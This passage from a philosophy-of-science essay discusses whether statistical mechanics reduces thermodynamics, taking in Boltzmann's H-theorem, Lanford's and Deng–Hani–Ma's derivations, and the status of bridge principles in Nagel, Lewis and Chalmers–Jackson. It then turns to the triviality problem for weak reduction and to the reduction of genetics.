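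2. *H* adds up contributions from all velocities, so reversing every velocity leaves it unchanged.
3. If *H* falls during the first motion, it therefore rises during the second.
4. Mechanics and the definition of *H* are true of both motions, so they do not entail that *H* never rises.

The gas with molecules in separate lanes had already shown that not every gas approaches equilibrium, but a single stray molecule would spoil that arrangement. Loschmidt's argument is harder to dismiss as a special case because it pairs every gas that approaches equilibrium with one that moves away from it. It also applies to any larger set of premises that is true of a motion whenever it is true of the reversed motion. To derive the approach to equilibrium, A must therefore treat the beginning of a motion differently from its end.

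Molecular chaos does this because it applies to molecules about to collide, not to those that have just collided. Two molecules that have just bounced off each other have correlated velocities. If their motion is reversed, they are about to collide while still correlated, so the assumption fails. *In Praise of Clausius Entropy* (2020) quotes the mathematician Oscar Lanford, who attributed the irreversibility to this assumption because everything else in the derivation is ordinary mechanics. He added that the assumption must involve more than statistical independence.

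Boltzmann replied with a statistical argument. Dekkers and Landsman (2025), in *Irreversibility and randomness*, point out that his 1872 paper did not treat the exact state of the gas as random, whereas his 1877 paper gave every microscopic state the same probability. On the later view, gases that move away from equilibrium are possible but extremely rare. *Irreversibility and typicality* (2019) describes this as a conjecture about the "overwhelming majority" of initial conditions.

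A short calculation shows how rare they are. If each of *N* molecules is equally likely to be in either half of a box, the chance that all are in the left half is 1 in 2*ᴺ*. Newtonian motion preserves volume in the space of possible states, so the states that will have every molecule in the left half one second from now take up exactly as much of that space as the states in which they are all there now. Their share of the space is about 8 × 10⁻³¹ for 100 molecules and 1 in 10 to the power 1.8 × 10²³ for 28 grams of nitrogen.

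The reply derives a corrected claim, that nearly every gas approaches equilibrium, in place of the original claim that every gas does. It also leaves a problem about the past. Suppose someone finds a gas halfway through spreading out. Almost all the microscopic states that fit its appearance will lead to a more even spread, but by the same count almost all of them also came from a more even spread. Dekkers and Landsman quote the mathematician Harold Grad, who wrote in 1958 that *H* can only decrease in either direction of time. They agree with him that the Boltzmann equation supplies no arrow of time. The assumption of independence has to apply at the start of the process, and the equation does not determine which end is the start.

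Even a complete derivation of this tendency might not reduce the second law of thermodynamics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues consider that law successfully reduced to statistical mechanics, while Giovanni Valente questions this. He distinguishes the second law from the "Minus First Law", the principle that isolated systems settle into equilibrium by themselves.

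### Assuming chaos only at the start

Boltzmann had to assume molecular chaos at every moment, but Lanford proved in 1975 that assuming it at the start is enough, at least for a while. He modelled the molecules as hard spheres of diameter *ε*, which exert no force until they touch. In the Boltzmann–Grad limit, the number of molecules *N* grows and *ε* shrinks so that *Nε*² stays fixed. Each molecule keeps colliding at about the same rate, while the share of space that the molecules fill, proportional to *Nε*³, goes to zero. In the random initial state, the molecules are independent of one another except that they cannot overlap, and they all have the same continuous probability density, which makes high speeds very unlikely. In the limit, the density of the gas follows the Boltzmann equation. According to *Probability as typicality*, this is a result about the vast majority of microscopic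 states, not merely about the average over them.

According to the same work, the time covered is about a fifth of the average interval between a molecule's collisions. Bodineau and colleagues give that interval as roughly a billionth of a second for an ordinary gas. The time covered is too short to watch a gas fill a box but long enough for *H* to fall, so Lanford had shown that reversible mechanics and the irreversible equation are compatible.

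Loschmidt can't reverse the velocities at the end and apply the theorem again, because the theorem requires independence in a strong sense at the start but guarantees it only in a weaker sense later. The weaker sense leaves out a very small set of states, which Grad described roughly as pairs of molecules that have recently collided. After a reversal, those pairs determine what happens next. *One-sided convergence in the Boltzmann-Grad limit* (2016) studies such sets and finds that they are not symmetric under time reversal.

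Except in special cases, such as a gas expanding into empty space, extending the theorem to longer times took almost fifty years. Lanford wrote the density as a sum over possible collision histories, and beyond a short time there are so many histories that the sum diverges. Deng, Hani and Ma (2024), in *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard sphere dynamics*, divided the time into short layers. At the end of each layer, they separated out the molecules that were still independent and compared their density with the solution of Boltzmann's equation. They kept a full history only for molecules that had become correlated.

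The troublesome histories contain loops, as when two molecules collide, separate and then meet again. Very small molecules must travel in almost exactly the right directions to do this, so a loop makes a history less likely by some power of *ε*. The difficulty is that loops can overlap, and one coincidence may produce several. Most of the proof is an algorithm for cutting complicated histories into simple pieces. Deng and colleagues used it to show that the loops reduce the probability by more than the number of possible histories increases it. For groups of up to |log *ε*| molecules, the joint density differs from a product of independent densities by at most *ε* to a fixed positive power.

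Their theorem still assumes hard spheres, the dilute limit and a random initial state of nearly independent molecules. The initial density must vary smoothly across space, and high speeds must again be very unlikely. The result holds for as long as the Boltzmann equation has a suitably bounded solution. Bodineau and colleagues note that mathematicians can guarantee solutions over long times only in special settings, such as close to equilibrium. Requiring such a solution is an odd premise for a reduction, because it concerns the equation being derived and not the molecules. But it seems reasonable, because without a well-behaved solution there is nothing definite to compare the gas's behavior with.

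### From gases to fluids

In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert asked, as part of his sixth problem, for a rigorous derivation of the laws of continuous matter from the motion of atoms. Deng, Hani and Ma (2025), in *Hilbert's sixth problem*, completed the derivation that goes through Boltzmann's equation. They first extended their theorem to a periodic box in two or three dimensions, where a molecule that leaves through one side re-enters through the opposite one. This part of the proof needed a new algorithm because there is no limit on how many times a fixed number of spheres can collide in the box, whereas in infinite space they can collide only a limited number of times before they fly apart. They then let the collision rate grow without bound and obtained two standard sets of fluid equations.

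These results assume more about the initial state than the 2024 theorem does. The derivation of the incompressible Navier–Stokes–Fourier equations, which describe slow flow with viscosity and heat conduction, assumes that the gas starts very close to equilibrium, with small disturbances of a prescribed form. The derivation of the compressible Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, assumes that the velocities at each place start near Maxwell's distribution, again with prescribed corrections. Both derivations also assume that the fluid equations have a smooth solution over the period in question, which excludes shock waves.

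The theorem also requires the collision rate to grow very slowly as the molecules shrink, staying well below the square root of log |log *ε*|. For nitrogen at atmospheric pressure in a box one metre wide, that square root is about 1.8, while the collision rate in the same units is over three million. The theorem is about a limit, and whether it justifies using the equations for a real gas is a further question about idealization.

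Gao (2025), in *Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"*, accepts that the mathematics is rigorous but denies that it solves Hilbert's problem. One of Gao's objections is that the share of space filled by molecules goes to zero, so the equations describe a thin gas and not a dense fluid such as water. This is correct, and it limits the result, because water also obeys the Navier–Stokes equations and the derivation does not explain why. The 2024 paper claimed a resolution only for "a rarefied, hard sphere gas", and Bodineau and colleagues describe the direct derivation for dense systems as far from understood. Gao also argues that raising the collision rate makes the gas dense, which destroys molecular chaos. This objection is weaker, because the share of space filled is proportional to the collision rate times *ε*, and it still goes to zero when the collision rate grows as slowly as Deng and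 colleagues allow.

Several results from 2026 relax the remaining assumptions. Deng, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from dynamics of short-range potentials*, replaced hard spheres with molecules that repel each other at short range. Such encounters take time, so a third molecule can join in before the first two separate. A few molecules may also collide an unlimited number of times in a short period, and the proof treats each such series of collisions as a single event. They also describe a proof that the AI company OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. That proof covers three dimensions and allows forces that are partly attractive, as those between real molecules are, but it gives no rate of convergence. *A Periodic Long-Time Boltzmann–Grad Limit in Every Fixed Dimension d ≥ 4* (2026) extends the result for a periodic box to higher dimensions, and *Boltzmann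 Equation and Hard Sphere Gas with Singular Initial Data* (2026) considers less regular initial densities. Before these papers, Bodineau and colleagues listed forces of unlimited range as a fully open problem.

Deng, Jiang and Wu still assume that the molecules start out random and nearly independent. Dekkers and Landsman call justifying this assumption a major open problem. They think it has little or nothing to do with the "past hypothesis", the proposal that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. They also want to know which individual gases follow the Boltzmann equation, since a theorem about probabilities does not identify them. They suggest requiring the exact initial state to be algorithmically random, which roughly means that it passes every computable test for randomness. So far they have done this only for two toy models, because the full Boltzmann equation is too complicated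 for their method. They think such randomness is sufficient for irreversible behaviour but much stronger than necessary.

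## Bridge principles: definitions or further assumptions?

The derivation of the gas law used the equation 2*E*/3 = *kT*, marked D as a definition, to connect temperature with molecular energy. If the equation is a claim about the world that could have turned out false, it belongs in A, and the gas law reduces only weakly even to the full kinetic theory. The laws of light would likewise reduce only weakly to Maxwell's equations, since physicists had to discover that light is electromagnetic radiation. Strong reduction would be limited to mathematics and a few cases where both theories share a vocabulary.

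### Nagel's three readings

Nagel thought a linking statement could be one of three things:

- A logical connection: the established meaning of T2's term already contains the link, and anyone can find it by analysing the term.
- A convention: someone decides that the term shall correspond to a certain expression of T1.
- A factual hypothesis: whenever the state that T1 describes occurs, so does the state that T2 describes, and evidence has to show this.

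Nagel denied that the link between temperature and molecular energy follows from the meaning of "temperature", because no standard account of the kinetic theory tries to establish it that way. He found it harder to say whether the link is a convention or a factual hypothesis. The kinetic theory is about molecules that nobody can observe directly, so experimenters cannot test it until some rule connects one of its terms to a measurement. If 2*E*/3 = *kT* is that rule, no experiment can test the equation. But a physicist can instead connect the theory to measurements of viscosity or heat flow, calculate the molecular energy from those, and treat the equation as a hypothesis by checking whether that energy is proportional to the temperature. Nagel concluded that the equation's status depends on how someone sets out the theory, which implies that the same reduction could be strong in one textbook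 and weak in another.

Even if the link is a convention, physicists cannot choose just any definition. Measured from the ground, the molecules in a cylinder of nitrogen at 300 K have about 23% more kinetic energy in an airliner flying at 250 metres per second than on the runway. A definition based on that energy would put the gas at 370 K, but a thermometer in the cylinder would still read 300 K. To match the thermometer, the definition has to count only motion relative to the gas as a whole.

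Treating the link as a hypothesis also raises a problem, because assuming the link amounts to assuming the gas law. The derivation establishes *pV* = 2*E*/3 before it introduces temperature. Given that equation, the link, 2*E*/3 = *kT*, is true exactly when the gas law, *pV* = *kT*, is. Nagel accepted that physicists would call the link ad hoc if the gas law were the only law it helped to derive. Support for the link has to come from the other laws that the kinetic theory connects.

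### Definitions and glue

Mahner and Bunge distinguish reductive definitions from the postulates that join two theories in a merger. Both kinds of sentence contain terms from both theories, so we can't tell them apart by their form. A better test is how scientists respond to an apparent counterexample.

The bridge principle "a gene is a stretch of DNA" works like a hypothesis, so it counts as a further assumption rather than a definition. Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word "gene" in 1909 for whatever parents pass on that accounts for inherited traits, without saying what it was made of. Biologists later found that influenza viruses carry their hereditary information in RNA. If the principle were a definition, they would have had to conclude that influenza has no genes. Instead, they gave up the claim that all genes are made of DNA.

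It would also be a poor definition because most human DNA lies outside what biologists usually count as genes, so a definition would have to pick out the right stretches. Sticker (2026), in *The Architecture of Inter-Level Representation*, lists what has frustrated attempts to do so, including overlapping genes, regulatory sequences and genes whose product is RNA. A biologist could still stipulate that a gene is a region that the cell copies into a working RNA molecule. This is a genuine definition, but it may not fit the laws that one wants to derive. For example, the ability to digest milk as an adult is inherited much as Mendel's laws describe. In many Europeans, the variant responsible lies outside the gene for lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar, and inside a neighbouring gene. Mendel's laws here describe the inheritance of a regulatory site, which is not a gene under the stipulated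 definition.

The distinction between definitions and further assumptions is clear in principle, but a stipulation belongs in D only if the laws derived with it are still recognisably the laws of T2.

### Bridges as identities

A bridge principle could instead state an identity. On this view, temperature *is* mean molecular energy and doesn't merely accompany it. PhilPapers credits the discussion of identities in bridge principles to Lawrence Sklar (1967), and Robert Causey developed the idea in the 1970s. Their main argument is that a correlation calls for an explanation and an identity does not. If the mayor of a town turns up wherever the owner of the bakery does, people will want to know why. Once they learn that the mayor is the owner, the coincidence needs no further explanation, though they may still ask how the mayor came to buy the bakery.

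The Wiedemann–Franz law in physics is an example of a bridge that is only a correlation. At a given temperature, a metal's ability to conduct heat is proportional to its ability to conduct electricity, by nearly the same factor for every metal, so we can calculate one from the other. Yet nobody thinks that heat conduction is electrical conduction, and the correlation needed an explanation, which is that the same free electrons carry most of the heat and the current. A derivation that rests on an unexplained correlation, unlike one that rests on an identity, has a law that needs explaining among its premises.

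Whether identities belong in D or in A is less obvious. Saul Kripke argued in the 1970s that a true identity such as "heat is molecular motion" could not have been false, even though people needed evidence to discover it. *Materialism and Qualia* distinguishes this identity from the contingent claim that what causes our sensations of warmth and makes mercury expand in thermometers is the motion of molecules. Kripke's identities are like strict definitions in that they could not have been false, but unlike definitions, they need evidence. They go in D if we sort premises by whether they could have been false, and in A if we sort them by whether they need evidence.

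Sorting bridge principles by whether they could be false can make D superfluous. If the identity could not have been false, then no possible situation makes T1 true and the identity false, so T1 alone entails whatever T1 and the identity entail together. Logicians avoid this by using a narrower notion of entailment that depends on the form of the sentences, under which the identity is a premise like any other.

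Identities also raise a puzzle about the direction of reduction because, as van Riel points out in *From Water to H2O*, identity is symmetric and reduction is not. If water is H2O, then H2O is water, but nobody reduces chemistry to talk of water. Van Riel attributes this asymmetry to the concepts. For example, mosquito larvae sink when someone adds washing-up liquid to their pond, and we can explain this by a drop in the water's surface energy or by the breaking of hydrogen bonds. Both explanations are about the same event, but the chemical concepts are better suited to explaining it. For reductions between theories, a simpler answer is that the kinetic theory, with the identity as a premise, entails the gas law but is not entailed by it.

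The argument from explanation gives a reason to prefer an identity once someone has proposed it, but it does not show that the identity follows from anything. On the usual view, scientists adopt the identity because it makes their overall theory simpler, so it remains a further assumption.

### Lewis's argument

David Lewis denied that scientists have this choice. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), he argued that a bridge principle can follow from T1 and the meanings of T2's terms. He applied the argument to mental states in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972).

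His illustration is a detective who tells the guests in a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr Body, and describes what each of them did. The guests have never heard these names, but they understand X to be whoever did the things the story ascribes to X, and likewise for Y and Z. If they then learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, they have to conclude that X is Plum, and they do not need to appeal to simplicity to do so.

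Scientific terms work in the same way, according to Lewis. Let *t* be a term that T2 introduces, and write T2's claims as T2[*t*]. Replacing *t* with a variable gives T2[*x*], a description of a role that something might fill. Suppose that *r* is an expression in T1's vocabulary. Then:

1. *t* is the one and only thing that fills the role T2[*x*] (by the definition of *t*).
2. *r* fills the role T2[*x*], and nothing else does (by T1).
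3. Therefore *t* = *r*.
4. Therefore T2[*t*], because *r* fills the role and *t* is *r*.

Line 3 is the bridge principle and line 4 is T2. Only line 1 comes from outside T1, and if it is true by definition, the reduction is strong. The argument requires that T1 can express everything in the role except *t*. When T2 introduces several terms, we define them together, as with the three conspirators. This matters in psychology because every mental state's role involves at least one other mental state. For example, believing that it is raining makes people take umbrellas only if they also want to stay dry.

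Insulin is a good example. In 1909 Jean de Meyer proposed the name for a substance nobody had yet isolated, a secretion of the pancreas that lowers blood sugar. After Frederick Sanger worked out the amino acid sequence of the molecule that does this, by the mid-1950s, no one had to decide whether to identify insulin with that molecule.

The second half of line 2 is essential because if T1 entails only that *r* fills the role, something else may fill it too. Lewis noted that one can still infer *t* = *r* by adding T2 as a premise, because T2 implies that the role has a single filler. This gives someone who already accepts T2 a good reason to accept the identity, but it can't be used to reduce T2, because it assumes the theory that the reduction is meant to derive.

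### One filler for each role

Lewis held that a term names nothing if two things fill its role equally well, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two moons. He saw no reason why scientists should not hope that only one thing fills each role. Rudolf Carnap had earlier proposed that, when several things fill the role, the term names one of them without settling which.

Mice are a problem for Lewis's rule because they have two insulin genes, and their pancreas secretes two slightly different molecules that both lower blood sugar. Under the rule, "insulin" would name nothing in a mouse, but biologists say that mice have two insulins. Lewis could reply that the word names a type of molecule to which both belong. This seems right, but then T1 has to describe the type, and a phrase such as "any molecule that does what insulin does" would restate the role without specifying what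 fills it.

Variation between species is easier to deal with. Human and pig insulin differ by one amino acid, and we can treat "insulin in humans" and "insulin in pigs" as two roles. Butterfield and Gomes (2020), in *Functionalism as a Species of Reduction*, say the same about pain, which may be one state in a human brain and another in a mollusc's. Whether T2 keeps its general laws after such a division is a question about multiple realization, which is also central to Jaegwon Kim's functional model of reduction.

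Even where only one thing fills a role, T1 has to entail that nothing else does. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* uses the example of a theory of hormones, where biochemistry must contain the information that a certain gland secretes only the substance in question. Laws of chemical reaction do not include this. Lewis conceded that T1 sometimes needs strengthening before it yields the bridge principle, and that it makes little difference whether we call this strengthening T1 or adding the bridge by hand. But the choice is important for distinguishing weak from strong reduction, because a claim added to T1 for this purpose belongs in A.

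In some cases in physics, uniqueness has been proved. Butterfield and Gomes cite David Malament's result in special relativity. Roughly, it shows that Einstein's standard simultaneity relation is the only non-trivial one of its kind definable from an observer's straight path and the facts about which events could influence which.

If Lewis's argument is applied to the gas law, the role of temperature must include more than *pV* = *kT*. Otherwise the quantity *pV*/*k* would fill the role automatically and the law would be empty. The role can also include the fact that bodies in contact come to the same temperature. When a flask of helium and a flask of nitrogen in contact have both reached 300 K, the helium molecules move at about 1,370 metres per second and the nitrogen molecules at about 517, but their mean kinetic energies are equal. Mean kinetic energy, unlike mean speed, is therefore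 a candidate for the role.

Loschmidt's argument implies that mechanics alone does not entail that the energies even out. Showing that mean energy fills the role requires the same kind of statistical assumption that the gas law already needed. Lewis's argument can therefore remove the bridge principle from the extra assumptions, but it does not make the reduction to mechanics strong.

### Definitions that nobody wrote down

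According to line 1, a role gives the meaning of a term. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* treats this as an empirical hypothesis about language. One would test it by finding out what people say when they learn that two things fill a role. If they call the theory false, Lewis is right, and if they call it true, Carnap is. The case of the mice seems to count for Carnap, or at least against Lewis's strict version.

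The hypothesis is bolder for mental states. Nobody ever introduced "pain" in a theory, and Lewis called the story that someone had done so a myth. He claimed only that the word means what it would mean if the myth were true. He admitted that he had not tested this. The one piece of evidence he offered was that commonplaces about the causes and effects of mental states sound true by definition.

A further difficulty is that theories get revised. If the role comes from the current version of T2, every correction to T2 changes the meanings of its terms, but if it comes from the original version, a historian may know better than a physicist what "electron" means. Lewis left open which version to use. He also allowed a term to name whatever comes closest to filling its role, because he thought scientific theories are rarely true exactly as stated. This is sensible, but line 4 then yields only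 an approximation to T2.

Butterfield and Gomes drop the claim about meaning. In their version, the role only has to pick out one thing, and the bridge principle is still "mandatory, not optional" because it follows from the two theories together. They regard this as an improvement on Nagel, and it shows why anyone who accepts both theories must accept the identity. But if "pain is the only state that fills this role" is not a definition, it is one of T2's claims. Definition 3.11 then excludes it from both D, which contains only definitions, and A, which contains no hypotheses of T2. A strong reduction therefore requires line 1 to be true by meaning.

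### Whether the bridge is knowable a priori

A claim is knowable a priori if a person who understands it can come to know it without further evidence from experience. In *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap*, Block and Stalnaker (1999) denied that truths about water or life follow a priori from truths about particles, but held that both are wholly physical. Their view matters largely because of what it implies about consciousness. If water is physical even though truths about it can't be derived a priori from physics, then a failure to derive truths about consciousness in this way does not show that consciousness is non-physical.

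Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, replied that water passes. Their claim is that every ordinary truth about the large-scale world follows a priori from four bodies of information, which they call PQTI:

- P: all truths of microphysics, including the laws.
- Q: all truths about what conscious experiences are like.
- T: the statement that the world contains nothing beyond what P and Q require.
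- I: information about who and when one is.

P alone is compatible with the existence of angels, so T is added to exclude them. P and T describe the universe from no particular place, so if another planet had rivers of a similar liquid, XYZ, they would not determine whether our word "water" refers to H2O or to XYZ. I is added to settle this. Q is included because deciding whether something is hot or red may require knowing what experiences it causes.

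They argue first that PQTI implies how matter is arranged at every scale, how it behaves, and how it looks and feels to observers. They then argue that a person who knew all this about the stuff in lakes and taps, and who had the concept of water, could work out that the stuff is water, because that knowledge would rule out every possibility in which it was not.

This doesn't require a definition of "water". Chalmers and Jackson point to a well-known kind of example from Edmund Gettier. Smith has good but misleading evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones has no Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Readers can tell that Smith's belief is true and justified but isn't knowledge, even though decades of attempts have produced no accepted definition of knowledge. If Chalmers and Jackson are right, line 1 of Lewis's argument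 requires more than a bridge needs, because a competent speaker's ability to apply the concept would be enough.

*Blocking the A Priori Passage* objects that a person can use that ability to move from particles to water only if someone has already supplied principles connecting the two levels, and that supplying them makes the thesis trivial. Chalmers and Jackson are open to this charge at one point, where they ask whether it is a priori that the mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts, and say that anyone in doubt can add the principle to P. Adding it is harmless because physics uses the term "mass" at both scales. It would not be harmless to add "H2O is water", which they do not add. The dispute is about whether someone who grasps the concept can make the remaining connections without added principles, and Gettier's example makes it plausible that they often can.

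Even if Chalmers and Jackson are right, their argument would not establish many strong reductions. P contains the position and velocity of every particle, which is far more than any theory contains, and T and I are not laws of physics either. Most of PQTI therefore belongs in A in Definition 3.11. Their argument would show that bridge principles require no additional evidence once all those facts are given.

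### A third theory for the bridge

Sticker proposes that bridge principles belong to a separate bridge theory, which has a third role alongside the theory that describes how a system changes and the theory that describes what we observe. The central part of the bridge theory is a map from detailed states to coarser descriptions, such as from the positions and velocities of molecules to a temperature, pressure and volume. The alignment maps used on neural networks are similar. Many detailed states share one description, and the set of those states is the description's "contingent space".

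A bridge theory must do three things in order. A Partition fixes which detailed states count as the same. A Magnitude measures each resulting set by the logarithm of its volume in some chosen unit. A Closure then selects among the states in a set or gives them weights. With two dice, the Partition groups the rolls by their sum, so six combinations give a seven and one gives a two. Probabilities follow only once a Closure weights the combinations, and giving all 36 equal weight makes a seven six times as likely as a two. For gases, Boltzmann's assumption of molecular chaos is part of the Closure.

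Sticker argues that the usual picture, with only two theories, has no place for a Partition or a Closure. This may be a fair criticism of accounts that put every auxiliary premise inside T1 or T2, but Definition 3.11 already puts D and A outside both theories. A Partition is close to D, and a Closure is close to A. Sticker's proposal is more useful for the finer distinction it draws between choosing a description and assigning weights. Sticker also notes that mechanics supplies a natural measure of volume but not the unit.

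The fact that a map sends many states to one description is less convincing as an argument that T1 can never provide the bridge, because such a map may still be definable in T1. The mean kinetic energy of a gas is easy to define in mechanics, even though it has the same value for countless arrangements of molecules. But mechanics provides no reason to single out this quantity over others, and Lewis would look for that reason in the role of temperature.

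In Sticker's chemical example, four methods of analysing chemical bonds can give incompatible descriptions of the same quantum state, and quantum mechanics gives no basis for choosing between them. Zermelo's and von Neumann's definitions of the numbers also disagree, but arithmetic follows from set theory under either. Rival definitions of a bond would prevent a strong reduction only if none of them allowed chemists to derive the laws they use about bonds.

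## Which extra assumptions a reduction may use

If a bridge principle turns out to be a claim about the world, it belongs in A with the other hypotheses. Definition 3.11 requires only that neither theory contain these hypotheses, so it allows almost anything else in A. This includes assumptions about the mass of the Earth and the randomness of molecular motion, but also premises that would make nearly any theory reducible to any other.

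### Kinds of assumption

An initial condition gives the state of a system at one moment. A ball thrown straight up has height *x* = *x*₀ + *v*₀*t* − ½*gt*² after *t* seconds, where the starting height *x*₀ and starting speed *v*₀ are initial conditions that Newton's laws do not determine.

A boundary condition describes what happens at a system's edge. In 1747 Jean d'Alembert treated a vibrating string as two waves moving in opposite directions at speed *c*, so that its displacement is *f*(*x* − *ct*) + *g*(*x* + *ct*). The equation of motion allows *f* and *g* to have almost any shape. If the string cannot move at *x* = 0, then *g* must be *f* reversed and turned upside down. If it also cannot move at *x* = *L*, the motion must repeat every 2*L*/*c* seconds. A guitar string 0.65 metres long that carries waves at 143 metres per second therefore sounds at 110 hertz, and pressing a finger at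 its midpoint raises this to 220 hertz. The equation of motion is the same for both notes, and it doesn't entail either pitch without the boundary conditions.

Roberts and Thébault (2026), in *Semantic Completion*, argue that boundary conditions constrain a model through quantities that the model leaves out. The string equation has no term for the wood that holds the ends. The equations for water in a pipe omit the forces between the water and the wall, so physicists assume that the outermost layer of water stands still. Roberts and Thébault think that such conditions fit neither of the usual categories, laws of nature and mere matters of fact. If they are right, a boundary condition can look like a detail yet bring a fair amount of another theory into A, and the reduction is then close to a merger.

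In biology, most of the argument is about how the parts of a whole are arranged. The philosopher C. D. Broad claimed in 1925 that one could not deduce the behaviour of certain wholes even from complete knowledge of their components and "of their proportions and arrangements in this whole". The biologist Ernst Mayr made nearly the same claim in 1982, but Looijen (1998), in *Holism and reductionism in biology and ecology*, points out that Mayr dropped the words about arrangement. Mayr's claim is therefore far weaker. He denied only that knowledge of the parts is enough, which allows a weak reduction in which A describes the arrangement. Broad's claim rules out even that reduction, and Looijen doubts that many people still hold it.

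Statistical assumptions, such as molecular chaos, concern how common the various possible states are. The 1967 panel discussion *Do Life Processes Transcend Physics and Chemistry?* was about whether biology reduces to physics. In it, the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that physics itself had failed to reduce temperature, pressure and diffusion to the motion of particles, because all three rest on a further principle of randomness.

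Unlike the other kinds of extra assumption, idealizations are known to be false. Thermodynamics represents boiling by a jump in a derivative of the free energy. In statistical mechanics the free energy is −*k*_B*T* log *Z*, where *Z* is a sum over the possible states of the molecules. For finitely many molecules that derivative changes smoothly, so the jump appears only if the number of molecules is infinite, whereas a gram of water has about 3.3 × 10²². Franklin (2026), in *Against Rigour*, traces the dispute over this idealization to the late 1990s. Robert Batterman has argued that it counts against the reduction because it is unphysical. Butterfield replied that large finite systems behave almost as if there were a jump.

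A very simple magnet illustrates Butterfield's point. Suppose that *N* atoms always point the same way, all up or all down. Their average magnetization in a field of strength *h*, in suitable units, is tanh(*Nh*), a smooth curve that runs from −1 to 1. It climbs from −0.96 to 0.96 as *h* goes from −2/*N* to 2/*N*, and for 10²² atoms that interval is only 4 × 10⁻²² wide. No instrument could tell such a curve from a jump. The true premise that *N* is enormous can therefore do the work of the false premise that *N* is infinite, although what follows is a slightly corrected version of T2. (A full derivation would also have to show why the atoms turn together.)

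### The triviality problem

Let C be the conditional "if T1 and D, then T2", which is false only if T1 and D are true and T2 is false.

1. T1, D and C together entail T2.
2. C is the weakest premise that completes the derivation. If T1, D and some other A entail T2, then A cannot be true while T1 and D are true and T2 is false, so A entails C.
3. T2 entails C, because a conditional with a true consequent is true.

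If A may contain C, every theory is weakly reducible to every other theory about the same things. Banning all consequences of T2 from A, as line 3 suggests, does not prevent this. Let *p* be an unrelated claim, such as "Jupiter has more than fifty moons". T2 does not entail "T2 and *p*", so the ban allows that sentence, and T2 follows from it. A wider ban, on any premise that shares a consequence with T2, would exclude every premise, because any premise *q* entails "*q* or T2", and so does T2.

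We might require A to use only T1's vocabulary. This excludes "T2 and *p*" whenever T2 has terms that T1 lacks. But we can use the definitions in D to translate T2 into T1's vocabulary. Call the translation U. If *p* also uses only T1's vocabulary, "U and *p*" meets this requirement, and together with D it entails T2. This derivation doesn't use T1, so we might also require that A and D not entail T2 by themselves.

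The conditional "if T1, then U" meets both requirements. It uses only T1's vocabulary, and it does not entail T2 with the help of D alone, provided that T1 and U can both be false. In such a situation, the conditional is true because its antecedent is false, and the definitions hold as always, but T2 is false because U is. Once T1 is added, U follows, and then T2.

Suppose that T1 is the theory that all copper conducts electricity, and that someone defines "lamp grade" as "conducts electricity and glows in the dark". T2 is the theory that all copper stock is lamp grade. Let A be "if all copper conducts electricity, then all copper conducts electricity and glows in the dark". A passes both tests, so T1, which is a good theory, weakly reduces T2, which is absurd.

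A stricter rule would ban any assumption that T2 and D jointly entail. This excludes the conditional but still allows "if T1, then U, and also *p*". Worse, it excludes legitimate assumptions, such as the premise that copper bends without breaking, which the wiremaker's theory and definitions entail but anyone can check with a pair of pliers.

Refining a test that uses only logical form and entailment will not help. "All copper bends without breaking" and "all copper glows in the dark" have the same form, and each has the same logical relations to the theory it helps to derive, so any such test must accept both or reject both.

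A. J. Ayer's criterion of meaningfulness had the same problem. In 1936 he proposed that a statement is meaningful if, together with other premises, it entails some observation that those premises do not entail alone. Any piece of nonsense N passes, because N and "if N, then the sky is blue" entail that the sky is blue. Ayer tightened the criterion in 1946, but in 1949 Alonzo Church showed that the new version still admitted almost any statement.

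### Evidence, consistency and further use

The two claims about copper differ in the evidence available for them. A person who has never heard of the wiremaker's theory can find out that copper bends. The conditional "if T1, then U" does poorly by this standard, because someone who accepts T1 can support the conditional only by supporting U, which is T2 in other words. Nagel listed independent evidence for the premises among his further conditions, after the two formal ones, but given the triviality argument, it seems to do more than the formal conditions to separate real reductions from sham ones.

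A must also be consistent with T1, and idealizations strain this requirement. For example, the assumption that the number of molecules is infinite contradicts what physicists know about any sample of water. Franklin seems right that an idealization is acceptable to the extent that one can show from the lower level why it does no harm. The steepening curve begins to show this for the magnet. Butterfield went on to treat the infinite limit as part of a bridge principle, which makes the derivation fit Nagel's model. Franklin objects that this would not persuade anyone who already distrusted the limit.

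Franklin concludes more broadly that formal models of reduction distract philosophers, who argue about which bridge principles are permissible when they should be asking how the physics works. Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2010), in *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?*, defend Nagel's model, arguing that its supposed difficulties either disappear on inspection or are substantive questions that do not refute it. The triviality argument supports Franklin's view to the extent that satisfying a formal definition of weak reduction proves very little. But Franklin also grants that a rigorous argument makes clear which claims one must give up to reject its conclusion. For example, writing out the derivation of a phase transition shows that it assumes an infinite system, and only then can one ask whether that assumption is justified.

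Finally, a good assumption tends to be useful in more than one derivation. Maxwell's assumption that molecules move at random yields the gas law, and in 1860 he also used it to derive that the viscosity of a gas does not depend on its density. The result surprised him, but he and his wife Katherine confirmed it by experiment a few years later. A premise invented to yield the gas law would not have led to such a discovery. One can cheat on this test too, by joining a sham premise to a useful one, so the test has to apply to the part of A that the derivation at hand uses. Logic alone does not determine how to divide a premise into parts, so this takes some judgement.

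### The organization of the cell

In the late 1960s the philosopher Kenneth Schaffner argued that molecular biology reduces genetics if one takes the organization of the cell as given. Mahner and Bunge reply that this concedes their point, because whatever the derivation takes as given belongs in A, so the reduction is only weak. In *1953 and all that* (1984), Kitcher considered Schaffner's papers the most sophisticated defence of reductionism in genetics, but denied that molecular biology had reduced classical genetics or was on its way to doing so.

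Mendel's law of segregation states that an organism with two versions of a gene passes each to half of its eggs or sperm, on average. The laws of chemistry do not entail this, because they also hold in organisms that violate it. Some male mice carry one copy of a stretch of chromosome called the *t* haplotype and pass it to more than 90% of their offspring, because it impairs the sperm that lack it. To derive Mendel's law from chemistry, one has to add the assumptions that chromosomes come in pairs, that the members of a pair separate when eggs and sperm form, and that nothing favours one member over the other.

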